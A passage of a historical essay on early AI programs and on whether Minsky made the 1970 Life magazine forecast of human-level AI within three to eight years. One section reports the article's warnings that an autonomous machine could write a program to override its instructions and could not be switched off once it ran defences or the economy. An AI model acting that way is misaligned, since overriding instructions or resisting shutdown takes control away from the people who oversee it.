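| the volume of the pile | the pile's volume | different | no |

STUDENT also could not handle dependent clauses, and it had filled its computer's available memory. Charniak's own program, CARPS, dealt with calculus problems about moving ships and filling funnels that required more than equations. He wrote that understanding English in general was "at present beyond our abilities" and that limiting the topic made the problem much easier.

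In 1968 Minsky called STUDENT a prime example of "using meaning to solve linguistic problems", a remark that opens O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a chapter from Peter Norvig's programming textbook. But in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he said that it used "a lot of tricks". One problem asked for Bill's age, given facts about Bill, his father and his father's uncle. STUDENT could find the answer, 8, though it had no information about what an uncle is and did not connect "age" and "old" with time.

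Minsky did not mean this as a retraction. He went on to ask whether what people call meanings are also just "clever bags of tricks". If so, a machine might learn to understand English by collecting enough of them, and STUDENT had a couple of hundred. But its mistake about Paris suggests that a machine would also need tricks of a different kind, because adding words to the glossary would not help a program detect that it had no information about the trip.

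### Chess: Mac Hack

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at Project MAC who knew chess well, put much of that knowledge into Mac Hack VI. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits him with adding fifty heuristics to the ideas of an earlier MIT program. Chess programs of the period usually picked out plausible moves with a quick scoring formula, then searched through the possible replies. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, Mac Hack also kept a table of positions it had already evaluated, so it could avoid repeating work when different orders of moves led to the same position.

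In 1967 MIT's chess program became the first computer to play people in a chess tournament. It scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to a report of the event reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017). The reporter called it a beginner, with "extremely erratic" play and a very weak endgame, but credited it with a couple of pretty combinations.

Greenblatt soon improved it. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play a "creditable amateur tournament game" and noted that it had won the class D trophy, for one of the lower rating classes, at an amateur tournament in Massachusetts. The Computer History Museum gives its rating as 1400, about the level of a good high-school player. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1400 should score about 72 percent against one rated 1239.

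These ratings also help in judging Mac Hack's win over Hubert Dreyfus. The loss was a fair embarrassment for Dreyfus, but neither side played well. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes Herbert Simon, who enjoyed the game, calling it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" ("woodpusher" is chess slang for a weak player).

### Toy blocks: SHRDLU and Winston's learner

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU was the most impressive of these programs. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table of blocks, shown on a screen, and moved the blocks with a simulated arm. The table of blocks is the standard example of a micro-world, a small artificial domain chosen so that a program can be given all the relevant facts about it.

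Earlier programs had mostly looked for key words or worked out a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar as small programs that could check the scene while still analysing the sentence. If someone typed an order to put a small block on "the green cube which supports a pyramid", SHRDLU could find the cube that fitted the description. It then turned the order into a goal and worked out the steps, such as clearing enough space before putting the block down.

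In their proposal, Minsky and Papert included a long sample conversation with SHRDLU from 4 July 1970. When the operator mentioned "the pyramid" although there were several, SHRDLU printed that it did not understand the phrase. The operator defined a "steeple" as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built one. When the operator kept asking why it had picked up a certain pyramid, SHRDLU went back through four reasons before ending with "because you asked me to".

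Minsky and Papert warned readers twice not to make too much of this. The conversation, they wrote, "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation" and uses most of the program's vocabulary. SHRDLU would do worse if the operator changed the subject. It couldn't even discuss how the faces and edges of its own blocks were related. When the operator typed that the blue pyramid was nice, SHRDLU printed that it understood, but it had almost no information about liking things.

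Even so, SHRDLU was a big advance on STUDENT in six years. STUDENT rearranged phrases without representing what they referred to, whereas SHRDLU could compare phrases with a scene and remember what it had done there. It was reasonable to hope that someone could extend SHRDLU to larger and larger worlds. Minsky and Papert did not claim to know how hard that would be.

Patrick Winston's program, also from 1970, was perhaps better evidence of generality. It learned to describe structures such as an arch by comparing examples with near misses. From a near miss in which the two uprights touched, for example, it might learn that an arch needs a gap between them. Without much modification, it also solved some of the kinds of problem that Evans had written ANALOGY for. One would hope to see this if the field was moving towards general methods, though Minsky and Papert admitted that they knew "relatively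 little" about how far the program could go.

### What the laboratory asked ARPA to fund

The proposal to ARPA, AI Memo 185, came weeks after the *Life* article. Its immediate goals were practical systems for seeing and handling physical objects, understanding written English and stories, and doing advanced applied mathematics. The mathematical part was the furthest along. The laboratory gave two examples of hard technical problem-solving that had become "almost routine": MATHLAB, a system for manipulating formulas, and Stanford's DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules.

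Minsky and Papert thought the main problem was getting many different kinds of knowledge to work together in one system. They distinguished two views of why programs failed when their subject grew larger. Programs needed either faster machines or better general methods of search and deduction, according to the "power" theory, or better ways to express and use what people know, according to the "knowledge" theory. Minsky and Papert called the distinction a caricature but clearly favoured the knowledge theory, and they discouraged their students from working on general theorem-provers. Such a program did a presentable job with a small set of facts but ground "to an exponential stop" with a larger one.

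They were just as dismissive of early neural networks. The previous year they had published *Perceptrons*, a book about the mathematical limits of simple networks, and in the proposal they called the large amount of 1960s work on such machines "a serious deflection". They were badly wrong here about what would matter, since neural networks are the basis of present-day AI systems.

### Heterarchy, demons and PLANNER

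Vision was the clearest example of the new approach. In the Summer Vision Project of 1966, the group had hoped to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Four years later, its programs worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean". The group now wanted its programs to analyse a desk covered with books, pens and telephones.

The existing system worked in a fixed order. It measured brightness, looked for edges, turned them into lines, grouped the lines into objects and then tried to identify the objects. An early mistake spoiled every later stage. Minsky and Papert proposed "heterarchy", in which later stages could rerun earlier ones.

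A program by Arnold Griffith already did a little of this. Its first pass often missed real lines but seldom found false ones. A second part checked whether the lines made reasonable shapes and listed places where a line might be missing. The program then used slower, more reliable tests only at those places. Minsky and Papert reported that this was much more reliable than a single pass using the same amount of computing.

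Minsky and Papert also wanted each part of the system to explain its failures. SEE, a program by Adolfo Guzman, was good at sorting the lines in a drawing into separate solid objects, but it often failed on walls of similar blocks. It could report that the scene was repetitive instead of just reporting failure. A central "executive" program could then call Winston's program, which recognised repeating patterns. Minsky and Papert kept the executive in charge because they did not think they understood the problem well enough to let the parts communicate freely.

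PLANNER, a programming language designed by Carl Hewitt, was supposed to integrate all this. Most languages require a programmer to specify each step, but in PLANNER the programmer could write "A implies B" and have the machine use it in different ways. If A turned out to be true, the machine could add B to its stored facts. To establish B, it could try to establish A first. It could also record its reason for a conclusion, and withdraw the conclusion if the reason turned out to be false.

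The language also had "demons", instructions of the form "whenever X happens, do Y". In chess, for example, a demon could intercept any plan to move the king and check whether the right to castle still mattered. Once the king had moved, the demon would be useless and could be deleted. Without demons, the programmer would have to put the same check everywhere a king move might come up.

Much of this was still a plan. The laboratory was using a simplified version called MICRO-PLANNER, in which demons could respond efficiently only to simple patterns of symbols. Minsky and Papert said they had described the feature "wishfully", and that nobody knew how much computation a fuller version would need. They hadn't yet built the heterarchical vision system either.

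### Children's stories

The boldest part of the proposal was a plan to make a machine understand stories for young children. Eugene Charniak, who had written CARPS, was working on this as a graduate student. Minsky and Papert wrote that any six-year-old understood far more about time, space, cause, planning, giving and breaking than any of their programs did.

One of Minsky and Papert's examples was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. A child who understands the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. They rewrote the fable in a few very simple sentences to show that difficult English was not the obstacle. The machine would still need a concept of flattery, which it could hardly have without some idea of purpose, or of people saying things for reasons other than to inform.

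In another story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that takes her statement as true will conclude that the ball is bad. A more careful program might record only that Janet *thinks* the ball is bad, but Minsky and Papert called this "still dead wrong", because Janet wants the ball and is criticizing it to make Bill more willing to trade. To work out why this might fail, the program would also need a simplified model of Bill, who may realize what she is doing.

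They also considered giving each statement a probability of being true but rejected the idea, writing that "statistics unaided can do no good". Present-day language models learn largely from statistical patterns in text and have no trouble with Janet's offer. They may do this by forming internal models of people and their motives. If so, Minsky and Papert were partly right about what understanding requires, but not about how a machine would acquire it.

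Their own plan was to write small theories of flattery, bargaining, ownership and so on, and combine them. They called any such simplified model a "micro-world", including the models scientists use. For example, an engineer who assumes that a machine has no friction may calculate that it will shake infinitely hard at a certain frequency. That result is absurd, but it tells him where to look for a real vibration, which he can then study with a better model. A program would need a large collection of these false but useful models and some way to determine when each one no longer applies.

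They insisted, as Papert had against Dreyfus, that the list of what a reader must know was "only large", not endless. They expected new concepts to become harder to find and less necessary as the list grew, but they had no completed list to support this.

### The timescales in the proposal

Minsky and Papert gave no date in the proposal for human-level machine intelligence or for understanding children's stories. The timescales they did give are short or vague.

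| Timescale | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "the coming year" | mathematical work on geometry and on programming languages |
| "the next year or so" | improving the robot's handling of objects through better programs, before better hands |
| "two or three years" | when ARPA's projects would need better mechanical hands |
| "many man-years" | assembling the small theories needed for common sense |

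The last item is the most informative. Minsky and Papert thought that fewer than a million statements might be enough, but that nobody could reasonably begin such a large project without several convincing prototypes to choose from. They said they were "scouting out the problems" of making the prototypes, so they still had to solve those problems, build the prototypes and then spend many person-years on the knowledge itself. It is hard to see how anyone who believed this could expect a machine of average human intelligence in three years, and even eight would have been very fast.

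According to the proposal, the list of knowledge did not have to be complete, because a machine that knew "a certain amount" could start to learn for itself by reading, arguing and experimenting. This resembles the self-improving program of Minsky's 1966 article. Anyone who thought the threshold was close could still have hoped for rapid progress, but the proposal does not estimate how close it was, and says that researchers would find it only by learning much more about how to use knowledge.

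The lack of a date is only moderate evidence of what Minsky expected. ARPA did not demand deadlines, and a scientist may be more careful in a document he signs with a colleague than in conversation. Still, this was a request for money, and if he and Papert had believed they could achieve human-level intelligence within a few years, promising it would have been a strong selling point.

### How the laboratory worked

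In his 1983 introduction to the laboratory's early memos, Minsky wrote that the group's strategy had been "to be unscholarly". Its members assumed that almost everything they did was new, so they saw little need to review earlier work or double-check their own. He added that this assumption almost always turned out to be true.

Many of the memos were "little more than half-baked schemes" for colleagues to use. Finished work usually went into theses and journals, but the best ideas were often never written down, because people could explain them in a few minutes and saw no reason to do more. Minsky's 1974 memo on representing knowledge was one of his most influential papers, but at first everyone told him the idea was obvious, and he wrote it up only after he met someone who disliked it.

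The laboratory also attracted people who already believed in its goal. Minsky recalled that most authorities thought artificial intelligence was impossible, so the first students needed courage to join, and that science fiction had inspired them perhaps as much as scientific papers had. A group like this could easily have talked about short timelines without recording them, so the surviving documents may not reflect what its members said in conversation.

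Minsky's memoir is not a reliable source on those conversations either. He said he had written it quickly and did not want people to regard it as history. He called his memory "as treacherous as anyone's" and said that when he tried to recall those years, the images were too sharp and tidy, and showed "the ways things must have been" as much as how they really were.

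## What did Life magazine print in 1970, and did Minsky say it?

In November 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long denial, and in an interview published in 1997 he still called the quotation "made up". He probably talked to the reporter, Brad Darrach, about machines that educate themselves. But Darrach seems to have invented a scene elsewhere in the article, and Minsky probably did not give him that timetable without conditions.

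### Darrach's article

The article was about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach misspelled its name throughout *Shaky, the first electronic person*. In his account, a young scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopping at each open door until it found the platform in the fourth room. The platform was too high for its wheels, so Shakey pushed a ramp against it, detected that only one corner was touching, straightened the ramp and drove up to the block. Darrach wrote that he got "gooseflesh" when he realised that the robot was thinking the same thing he was.

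He introduced Minsky a few paragraphs later as a "42-year-old polymath" who spoke "with quiet certitude". In the quotation, Minsky expects a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" to arrive "in from three to eight years". As tests, he lists reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight. The machine will then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. If the machine had arrived in three years, it would have surpassed every human being by about the end of 1974.

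All five tests are real-world tasks rather than simplified laboratory problems. To grease a car, a machine must see and handle parts in a dirty, cluttered engine, but the laboratory's vision programs worked well only on clean geometric scenes. Jokes, office politics and most of Shakespeare depend on understanding what people want and what they think of each other, which was still far beyond the laboratory's programs.

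Darrach wrote that he smiled at his own credulity, like someone "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction", and then asked other AI researchers about Minsky's forecast. Many thought the timetable was "somewhat wishful". A common reply was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985. But according to Darrach, they all agreed that the machine would come.

If they did, the people he asked were unusually optimistic. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In the results that Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Later in his article, Darrach also mentioned computer experts who seriously doubted that circuits would ever match the finer workings of the mind.

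### The warnings about control

Darrach devoted much of the article to the danger of losing control of such machines, and quoted Minsky on it more than anyone else. Minsky supposedly feared that once a computer could design a better computer, "the spiral could get out of control". Darrach added that a programmer might instruct a machine to test its decisions for their value to people, but that an autonomous machine could, even without malice, write another program to override the instruction.

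Minsky is also supposed to have said that people could not simply switch the machine off. If a computer ran a country's economy or its defences, switching it off would be like cutting off the country's food supply. The Russians were supposedly only about three years behind, and would have the United States at their mercy if it switched its computer off. Once computers had control, people would survive "at their sufferance", and with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets".

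That last remark may not have been Minsky's. McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, credited the same idea to Ed Fredkin, another computer scientist at MIT, and dated it to more than forty years earlier. One man may have repeated the other's joke, or Darrach may have heard it from Fredkin, or from someone quoting him, and attributed it to Minsky, who was better known.

Most of the argument sounds like Minsky, who had made a similar one about self-improving programs in *Scientific American* four years earlier. He gave no date there, but the *Life* quotation includes timelines for machines to reach average human intelligence and to surpass it.

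In the article, Minsky seems exasperated with the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research. Darrach quoted him as saying that he had warned its officials "again and again" that they were entering "very dangerous country", but that they did not seem to understand.

Darrach gave Minsky's age as 42. Minsky turned 43 on 9 August 1970, so if the age was right on the day of the interview, the two men met before then. That would put the conversation close to 4 July, the date of SHRDLU's sample dialogue about toy blocks, when people at the laboratory had good reason to feel optimistic. However, Darrach also described a project that Minsky and Papert had begun "this fall", so he was still gathering material later. He may have got the age wrong.

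### What Shakey could really do

The best way to judge Darrach as a reporter is to compare what he wrote about SRI with the accounts of the people who built its robot, Shakey. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe the robot as an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera and a homemade laser rangefinder on top. The team gave it no arm, to keep the mechanics simple. It moved among half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that the low-resolution camera could pick out their edges. A computer elsewhere controlled it by radio.

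The version of the software that the team began writing around 1970 stored facts about these rooms as statements in formal logic, such as "box 1 is in room 2" or "door 1 is open". A planning program called STRIPS compared the statements with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If Shakey could not yet perform that action, STRIPS made whatever was missing into a new goal. For example, to push a box in the next room, Shakey had to be beside it, and to get there it had to go through a door, so STRIPS would put going through the door first in the plan.

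Another program, PLANEX, checked whether each step had worked. If something had gone wrong, it made a new plan from that point and reused what it could of the old one. If Shakey was closer to its goal than expected, PLANEX could skip the unnecessary steps.

Even to get Shakey through a door, the computer had to check a list of conditions, starting from the top each time and stopping at the first one that was true. If Shakey was lined up with an open door, it went through, using a routine the programmers had named "bumblethru". If it was near an open door but not in front of it, it lined itself up. If it was near a door and did not know whether the door was open, it took a picture. If the door was closed, it gave up, and if none of these conditions applied, it drove closer. Because the computer kept returning to the top of the list, a small mistake did not ruin the attempt.

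Shakey's abilities were impressive for their time and strongly influenced later robots, but it was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who knew the project well, remembers it "slowly and laboriously" building models of its surroundings and finding its way across one large room. He estimates that it probably never covered a kilometre in its working life. At the four miles an hour that Darrach described, it would have covered that distance in less than ten minutes.

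Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, had spent a lot of time with Darrach. He later told McCorduck, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that Darrach had described Shakey hurrying from office to office although the team "never demonstrated anything for him". The team was switching computer systems during Darrach's visit. Raphael also said the article contained many direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context".

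The technical history supports him. Kuipers and colleagues say that the team replaced Shakey's SDS 940 computer with a more powerful PDP-10 in 1970 and began rewriting most of the robot's software around the same time. Raphael also had less reason than Minsky to attack the article, because it made his robot look far better than it was. He may have wanted to avoid ridicule from colleagues who knew its limits, but he could have done that by calling the article exaggerated.

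Even so, Darrach did not make up the whole scene. Shakey did use a ramp to reach a block on a platform, and SRI's photographs of the experiment date from October 1969. As a teenager, Bill Gates saw the team's film about the robot, and he later remembered Shakey moving things so that it could go up a ramp. The remark about baseboards that Darrach attributed to an unnamed scientist is also accurate. The team had made the baseboards dark so that the camera could detect them, and Shakey used them to correct its estimate of its position.

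Darrach therefore seems to have seen the film, or heard the experiment described, and written about the experiment as if he had witnessed it in person. He moved it from a laboratory to an office corridor and described the robot as much faster than it was.

Darrach also wrote that with the right devices and basic instructions, Shakey could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, collecting rocks and even bridging crevices with planks. Muehlhauser calls this an absurd exaggeration, and quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's comment that the real Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". But scientists at SRI did think that machines like Shakey might someday explore places such as Mars. Darrach may have heard this hope for the distant future and turned it into a claim about Shakey itself.

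His other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", look careless. He also wrote that the chess program Mac Hack, which then played at the level of a good high-school student, would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. He gave no source for this estimate, but the program came from Minsky's laboratory. If the estimate did too, someone there expected very rapid progress.

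### Minsky's denials

Muehlhauser collected three reports that Minsky rejected the quotation. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, McCorduck wrote that he was "so exercised that he wrote a long rebuttal" denying "quotations attributed to him". The plural suggests that he objected to more than the forecast. Crevier wrote in his 1993 history that when Minsky saw the forecast in print, he "vehemently denied" having made it and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview for the computer scientist David Stork's 1997 book *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky told Stork that the quotation was "made up".

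All three reports go back to Minsky himself, so they are good evidence that he denied the quotation but not independent evidence of what he said. McCorduck was also close to the people she wrote about. In her 2019 memoir she recalled having known Minsky and the other founders for half a century and called them "American geniuses all of them". When she wrote that the AI community felt it had been the victim of "outright lies", she was passing on her friends' opinion.

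The date of the denial counts in Minsky's favour. By Crevier's account, he protested when the article appeared, before anyone could show that the forecast was wrong. McCorduck's history first came out in 1979, which also points to an early protest. If he had first disowned the forecast in 1978, people could fairly have suspected him of trying to avoid blame for a failed prediction.

But he had other reasons to be angry in November 1970. He and Papert were about to ask ARPA for money, and *Life* had just quoted him as saying that the Pentagon did not understand the danger of what it was paying for. Several of his colleagues, if Darrach reported them correctly, thought his timetable was wishful. He might therefore have denied the prediction just as angrily even if he had carelessly made it to Darrach.

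There is also a little evidence about how Minsky usually dealt with the press. In May 1967 the trade magazine Electronics (1967) reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because it sounded like sensational science fiction, and that he preferred to call his laboratory's machine a "visually controlled manipulator". It would be odd for someone so careful about a word to tell *Life* that a machine would soon be picking fights. But he did not object to dramatic ideas as such, since in 1966 he had told readers of *Scientific American* that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

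The hopes stated without dates in the ARPA proposal are probably better evidence, although Papert also signed the proposal and may have toned it down. Nobody seems to have found another document in which Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence within a decade.

### Evidence that Minsky said something like it

The unusually specific wording of the quotation suggests that Minsky may have said it. A writer inventing a forecast might have chosen a round number, such as five or ten years, whereas "from three to eight" sounds more like a person thinking aloud. Minsky could also have made up the list of five tests, which runs from reading Shakespeare to having a fight, on the spot.

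This is weak evidence, because Darrach was good at vivid detail. He described Shakey staring at the platform for "about five seconds" and nudging a ramp that was touching at only one corner, but Raphael said the demonstration never took place. Readers trust a story more when it includes such details, but a writer can easily add them.

The quotation also fits the direction of Minsky's earlier statements, but its dates fit much less well. He had said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, and in 1967 that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A generation from 1967 ends between 1987 and 1997, while three to eight years from the article ends in 1978 at the latest. Minsky would have had to bring his deadline forward by at least nine years between 1967 and 1970, just as his laboratory was finding out how hard it was to make a machine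 understand a children's story.

Darrach might also easily have read the general idea in print while preparing his article. Minsky's argument about self-improving programs had appeared in *Scientific American*, and Arthur C. Clarke had quoted it in *Playboy* in 1968. The quotation's similarity to Minsky's published opinions is therefore weak evidence that Darrach heard these words from him.

Darrach clearly did learn some things from someone at MIT, though. He wrote that Minsky and Papert had begun trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and he quoted Papert's joke that a computer needed a whole page of instructions before it knew that Mary, who had a little lamb, "didn't have it for lunch". The ARPA proposal, which *Life*'s readers could not have seen, describes very similar work on stories for young children. Wiesner's announcement of January 1971 also lists natural language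 and learning among the laboratory's main interests.

The joke about the lamb is a good summary of the problem the laboratory was working on. "Had" can mean "owned" or "ate", and a child who knows about pets, meals and nursery rhymes can pick the right meaning. Darrach seems unlikely to have invented a line that matched the group's unpublished research so closely, so at least one of his MIT quotations is probably close to genuine.

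Darrach's description of the project is less convincing. He called it "a two-year crash attack on the learning problem", but the proposal sets no two-year limit and includes an estimate of many person-years for the later stages. Papert or Minsky may have mentioned two years in conversation. If neither did, Darrach added a deadline to open-ended research, and he could have done the same to Minsky's forecast.

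Darrach's claim to have checked the forecast with other researchers is potentially stronger evidence. If he did ask several people about "Minsky's timetable" before the article came out, he had a timetable from Minsky, or thought he did, and did not just make one up while writing. But he named none of the people who told him "give us 15 years", and Raphael, who spent a lot of time with him, accused him of making up quotations.

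If Darrach's unreliability is a reason to reject the forecast, it is an equally good reason to doubt everything else he attributed to Minsky. That includes the warnings about control and the remark that the brain is "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat", even though these sound more like Minsky than the timetable does.

### What Minsky later said he had believed

In the 1997 interview, Minsky rejected the quotation and said that at the time he had believed in "realism". He explained this with John McCarthy's remark that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

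The earliest version of this remark that Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. In 1978 McCarthy gave the same range for domestic robots. The first record of Minsky quoting him is from 1981, when the range was four to 400. Muehlhauser found nothing from 1970, though he thought it possible that both men already held such a view.

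Taken literally, the range is very hard to reconcile with the 1967 forecast. It includes no probabilities for the dates within it, so we have to assume some. The simplest assumption is that every year from 4 to 400 is equally likely. A more generous one is that every doubling of the time is equally likely, so the machine is as likely to arrive in 4 to 8 years as in 100 to 200. There are about 6.6 doublings between 4 and 400, so each has a chance of about 15 percent.

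| Time allowed | Chance if every year is equally likely | Chance if every doubling is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 1% | 15% |
| 20 years | 4% | 35% |
| 30 years | 7% | 44% |
| 100 years | 24% | 70% |

Even on the generous assumption, someone who believed this range would think that artificial intelligence was more likely than not to take longer than a generation. In 1967 Minsky had been "convinced" of the opposite. It seems more likely that he adopted McCarthy's line in the late 1970s and then remembered having always thought that way than that he lost confidence in the three years after 1967, as his laboratory learned more about vision and common sense. He also gave different numbers in another interview, which Ireson-Paine posted online, where he said that machines would catch up with people in 100 to 500 years.

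Minsky also remembered being cautious in the 1960s. He had advised the director Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer called HAL converses fluently with a spaceship's crew. According to Stork, Kubrick asked Minsky innumerable questions about what computers might do 33 years later. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in January 2011, Minsky recalled being asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He said he had replied that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted "they'll understand what they're saying very well".

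In a related recording for Web of Stories, Minsky added that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. If he remembered correctly, his answer was a sincere guess about real computers, not a suggestion for the script.

This guess also conflicts with the 1967 forecast. The year 2001 was 34 years after the textbook came out, more than a generation by the usual reckoning. If the problem of artificial intelligence had been substantially solved by then, computers should have understood what they were saying. The two statements would be consistent if language were one of the few exceptions Minsky allowed for in 1967, but he had just listed ordinary language among the things machines were beginning to handle.

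Minsky was 83 when he told this story, and he pointed out that his answer had proved correct. People often remember their old predictions as better than they were, and they can misremember even simple facts. Stork, for instance, later remembered spending time with Minsky on *HAL's Legacy* "around 1999", two years after the book was published. Both of Minsky's recollections are weak evidence of what he would have said to a reporter in 1970.

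### Accurate, stripped of its conditions, or invented?

If the quotation is accurate, Minsky held a much more extreme opinion in conversation than he ever put in writing. That is conceivable, since he was a playful talker, his students shared his enthusiasm, and people speak more loosely to a visiting journalist than they write in a funding proposal. An accurate quotation would also explain why Darrach could ask other researchers about the timetable. But it would leave several things unexplained, above all the prompt and angry denial and the following month's proposal, in which Minsky and Papert described the basic problems of common sense as unsolved. Darrach would also have to have been much more careful in Cambridge than he was in California.

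Another possibility is that Minsky did mention three to eight years, but with a condition that Darrach left out. He might have said, for example, that once a program knew enough to learn by reading, it would take three to eight years to reach the level of an average person. That would fit his view that progress would be fast after a certain threshold and that nobody knew how far away the threshold was. He might also have been joking, since the list ends with "tell a joke, have a fight" and Darrach noticed him smiling at another point in the conversation.

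Minsky talked in a way that made this kind of mistake easy. If a reporter had left the doubt and the larger memory out of his 1961 remark about the IBM 704, Minsky would have been quoted as saying that a computer from 1954 could rival the human mind. Raphael's phrase "completely out of context" describes this sort of editing, and the claim about the moon looks like an example of it.

Minsky never seems to have offered this explanation himself. Someone whose words have lost an important condition usually says what the condition was, but Minsky told Stork that the quotation was "made up". The explanation is also suspiciously easy to defend, because one can always imagine a missing condition that would make the forecast reasonable.

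The remaining possibility is that Darrach invented the quotation outright, which is consistent with everything Minsky said and with Raphael's account of an imaginary demonstration. Darrach would have taken Minsky's known opinions about self-improving machines, added a date and some colourful tests, and put the result in quotation marks. He would also have had to invent the other researchers' reactions to the timetable, or ask them about a forecast he had made up. This would have been a considerable risk, since Minsky was well known and could answer back. It also does not fit Darrach's usual method especially well. In the cases that can be checked, he mostly exaggerated something real, such as the ramp or the work on children's stories.

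For that reason, the middle explanation looks the most likely, that Minsky said something about three to eight years and Darrach removed a condition or missed the tone. A reasonable guess gives it about a 50 percent chance, with a 35 percent chance that Darrach invented the timetable and a 15 percent chance that he reported it accurately. Someone who trusts Minsky's memory more would lower the first figure and raise the second. Raising the third by much is harder to justify, because it depends on Darrach's reporting, and his account of Shakey was unreliable.

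### The missing rebuttal

Minsky's rebuttal letter could change these figures a great deal. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy and what it said, and none seems to have been found since. Crevier wrote that Minsky "issued" the letter, which suggests that he sent it to several people, so a copy may survive in a colleague's files even if Minsky did not keep one.

Minsky's own papers are an obvious place to look. Another is the 1970–71 *SIGART Newsletter*, the bulletin of the American computing society's special interest group for AI, because he would have cared most about its readers' opinion. He may also have written to *Life*, which printed letters from readers.

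The rebuttal would be better evidence than anything Minsky said in later decades, because he wrote it when the conversation was fresh and the forecast had not yet failed. If he explained what he had told Darrach about timing, that would support the idea that a condition was lost. If he wrote that they had never discussed dates, it would become much more likely that the quotation was invented. If he complained about the robot, the Pentagon and the pets but said little about the three to eight years, the quotation would look more accurate. Darrach's interview notes would be better evidence still, since the rebuttal can give only Minsky's side.

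## How far off were the forecasts?

The 1967 forecast failed whether a "generation" means twenty, twenty-five or thirty years, and the *Life* quotation was wrong by decades. The 1961 remark is harder to fault, because Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people. By December 2026 most of what he expected in 1967 had happened, about thirty to forty years after his deadline.

### The 1967 forecast in 1987, 1992 and 1997

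Minsky gave no test for his forecast, so anyone who scores it has to choose one. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Minsky's sentence does not require a single machine, so a fair test is whether machines together could do most kinds of mental work about as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", but its vagueness hardly matters here because machines fell so far short of the test by the dates in question.

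In 1987 the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and saved about $10 million a year with them. The average of about $100,000 per system suggests small tools that helped employees with one part of their work. The best chess programs played at master level, but no program could discuss an everyday subject with a stranger, or read an ordinary newspaper story and answer reasonable questions about it.

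Little had changed five years later. In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost narrowly to the world champion, and people could dictate to a computer if they paused after each word. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, ended that year without producing any.

The last date is the most favourable to Minsky. By the end of 1997, Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, a theorem-proving program had settled an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and shops sold software that could transcribe continuous speech. But none of these programs could do what the others did, and the dictation software turned sounds into words without representing what the sentences meant. Machines still could not follow a children's story, recognise most of the objects in a family photograph, write a sensible letter about a new problem or do most office jobs. Far more than a "few compartments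 of intellect" were still beyond machines, so the forecast was false at all three dates.

### The *Life* quotation by 1978

The forecast in *Life* can be checked against what happened, whoever was responsible for its wording. If it had been correct, the machine would have arrived between November 1973 and November 1978 and passed five tests.

The first predicted ability was reading Shakespeare. Computers of the 1970s could store the plays and index every word, but they could not understand them. SAM, a program written at Yale in the mid-1970s, answered questions about very short stories set in restaurants. Its programmers had given it a script of what usually happens in a restaurant, where a customer sits down, orders, eats and pays, but nobody had written one for *Hamlet*.

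No robot could grease a car either. Industrial robots welded car bodies by repeating fixed movements, and would have made the same movements if the car had not been there. The closest thing to a robot mechanic was probably Freddy, built in Donald Michie's department at the University of Edinburgh. In 1973 it used a camera to find the parts of a wooden toy car in a heap, then put them together.

Programs could not play office politics, since they could not yet deal with Janet's attempt to trade a lollipop for Bill's ball. A computer can easily print a joke that a programmer has stored, so the test presumably requires a new one. Programs that made up simple punning riddles appeared only in the 1990s.

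The fight is the one test that a machine of the period arguably passed. PARRY, written by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby at Stanford in 1972, imitated a paranoid patient. It kept numerical levels of anger, fear and mistrust, and gave hostile replies if the user raised the wrong subject. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not reliably distinguish PARRY from real patients. If a quarrel counts as a fight, PARRY could have one before the earliest date in the quotation, but it could talk about very little else. By 1978, machines had passed at most one of the five tests, and none had the general intelligence of an average person.

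### "Within our lifetime"

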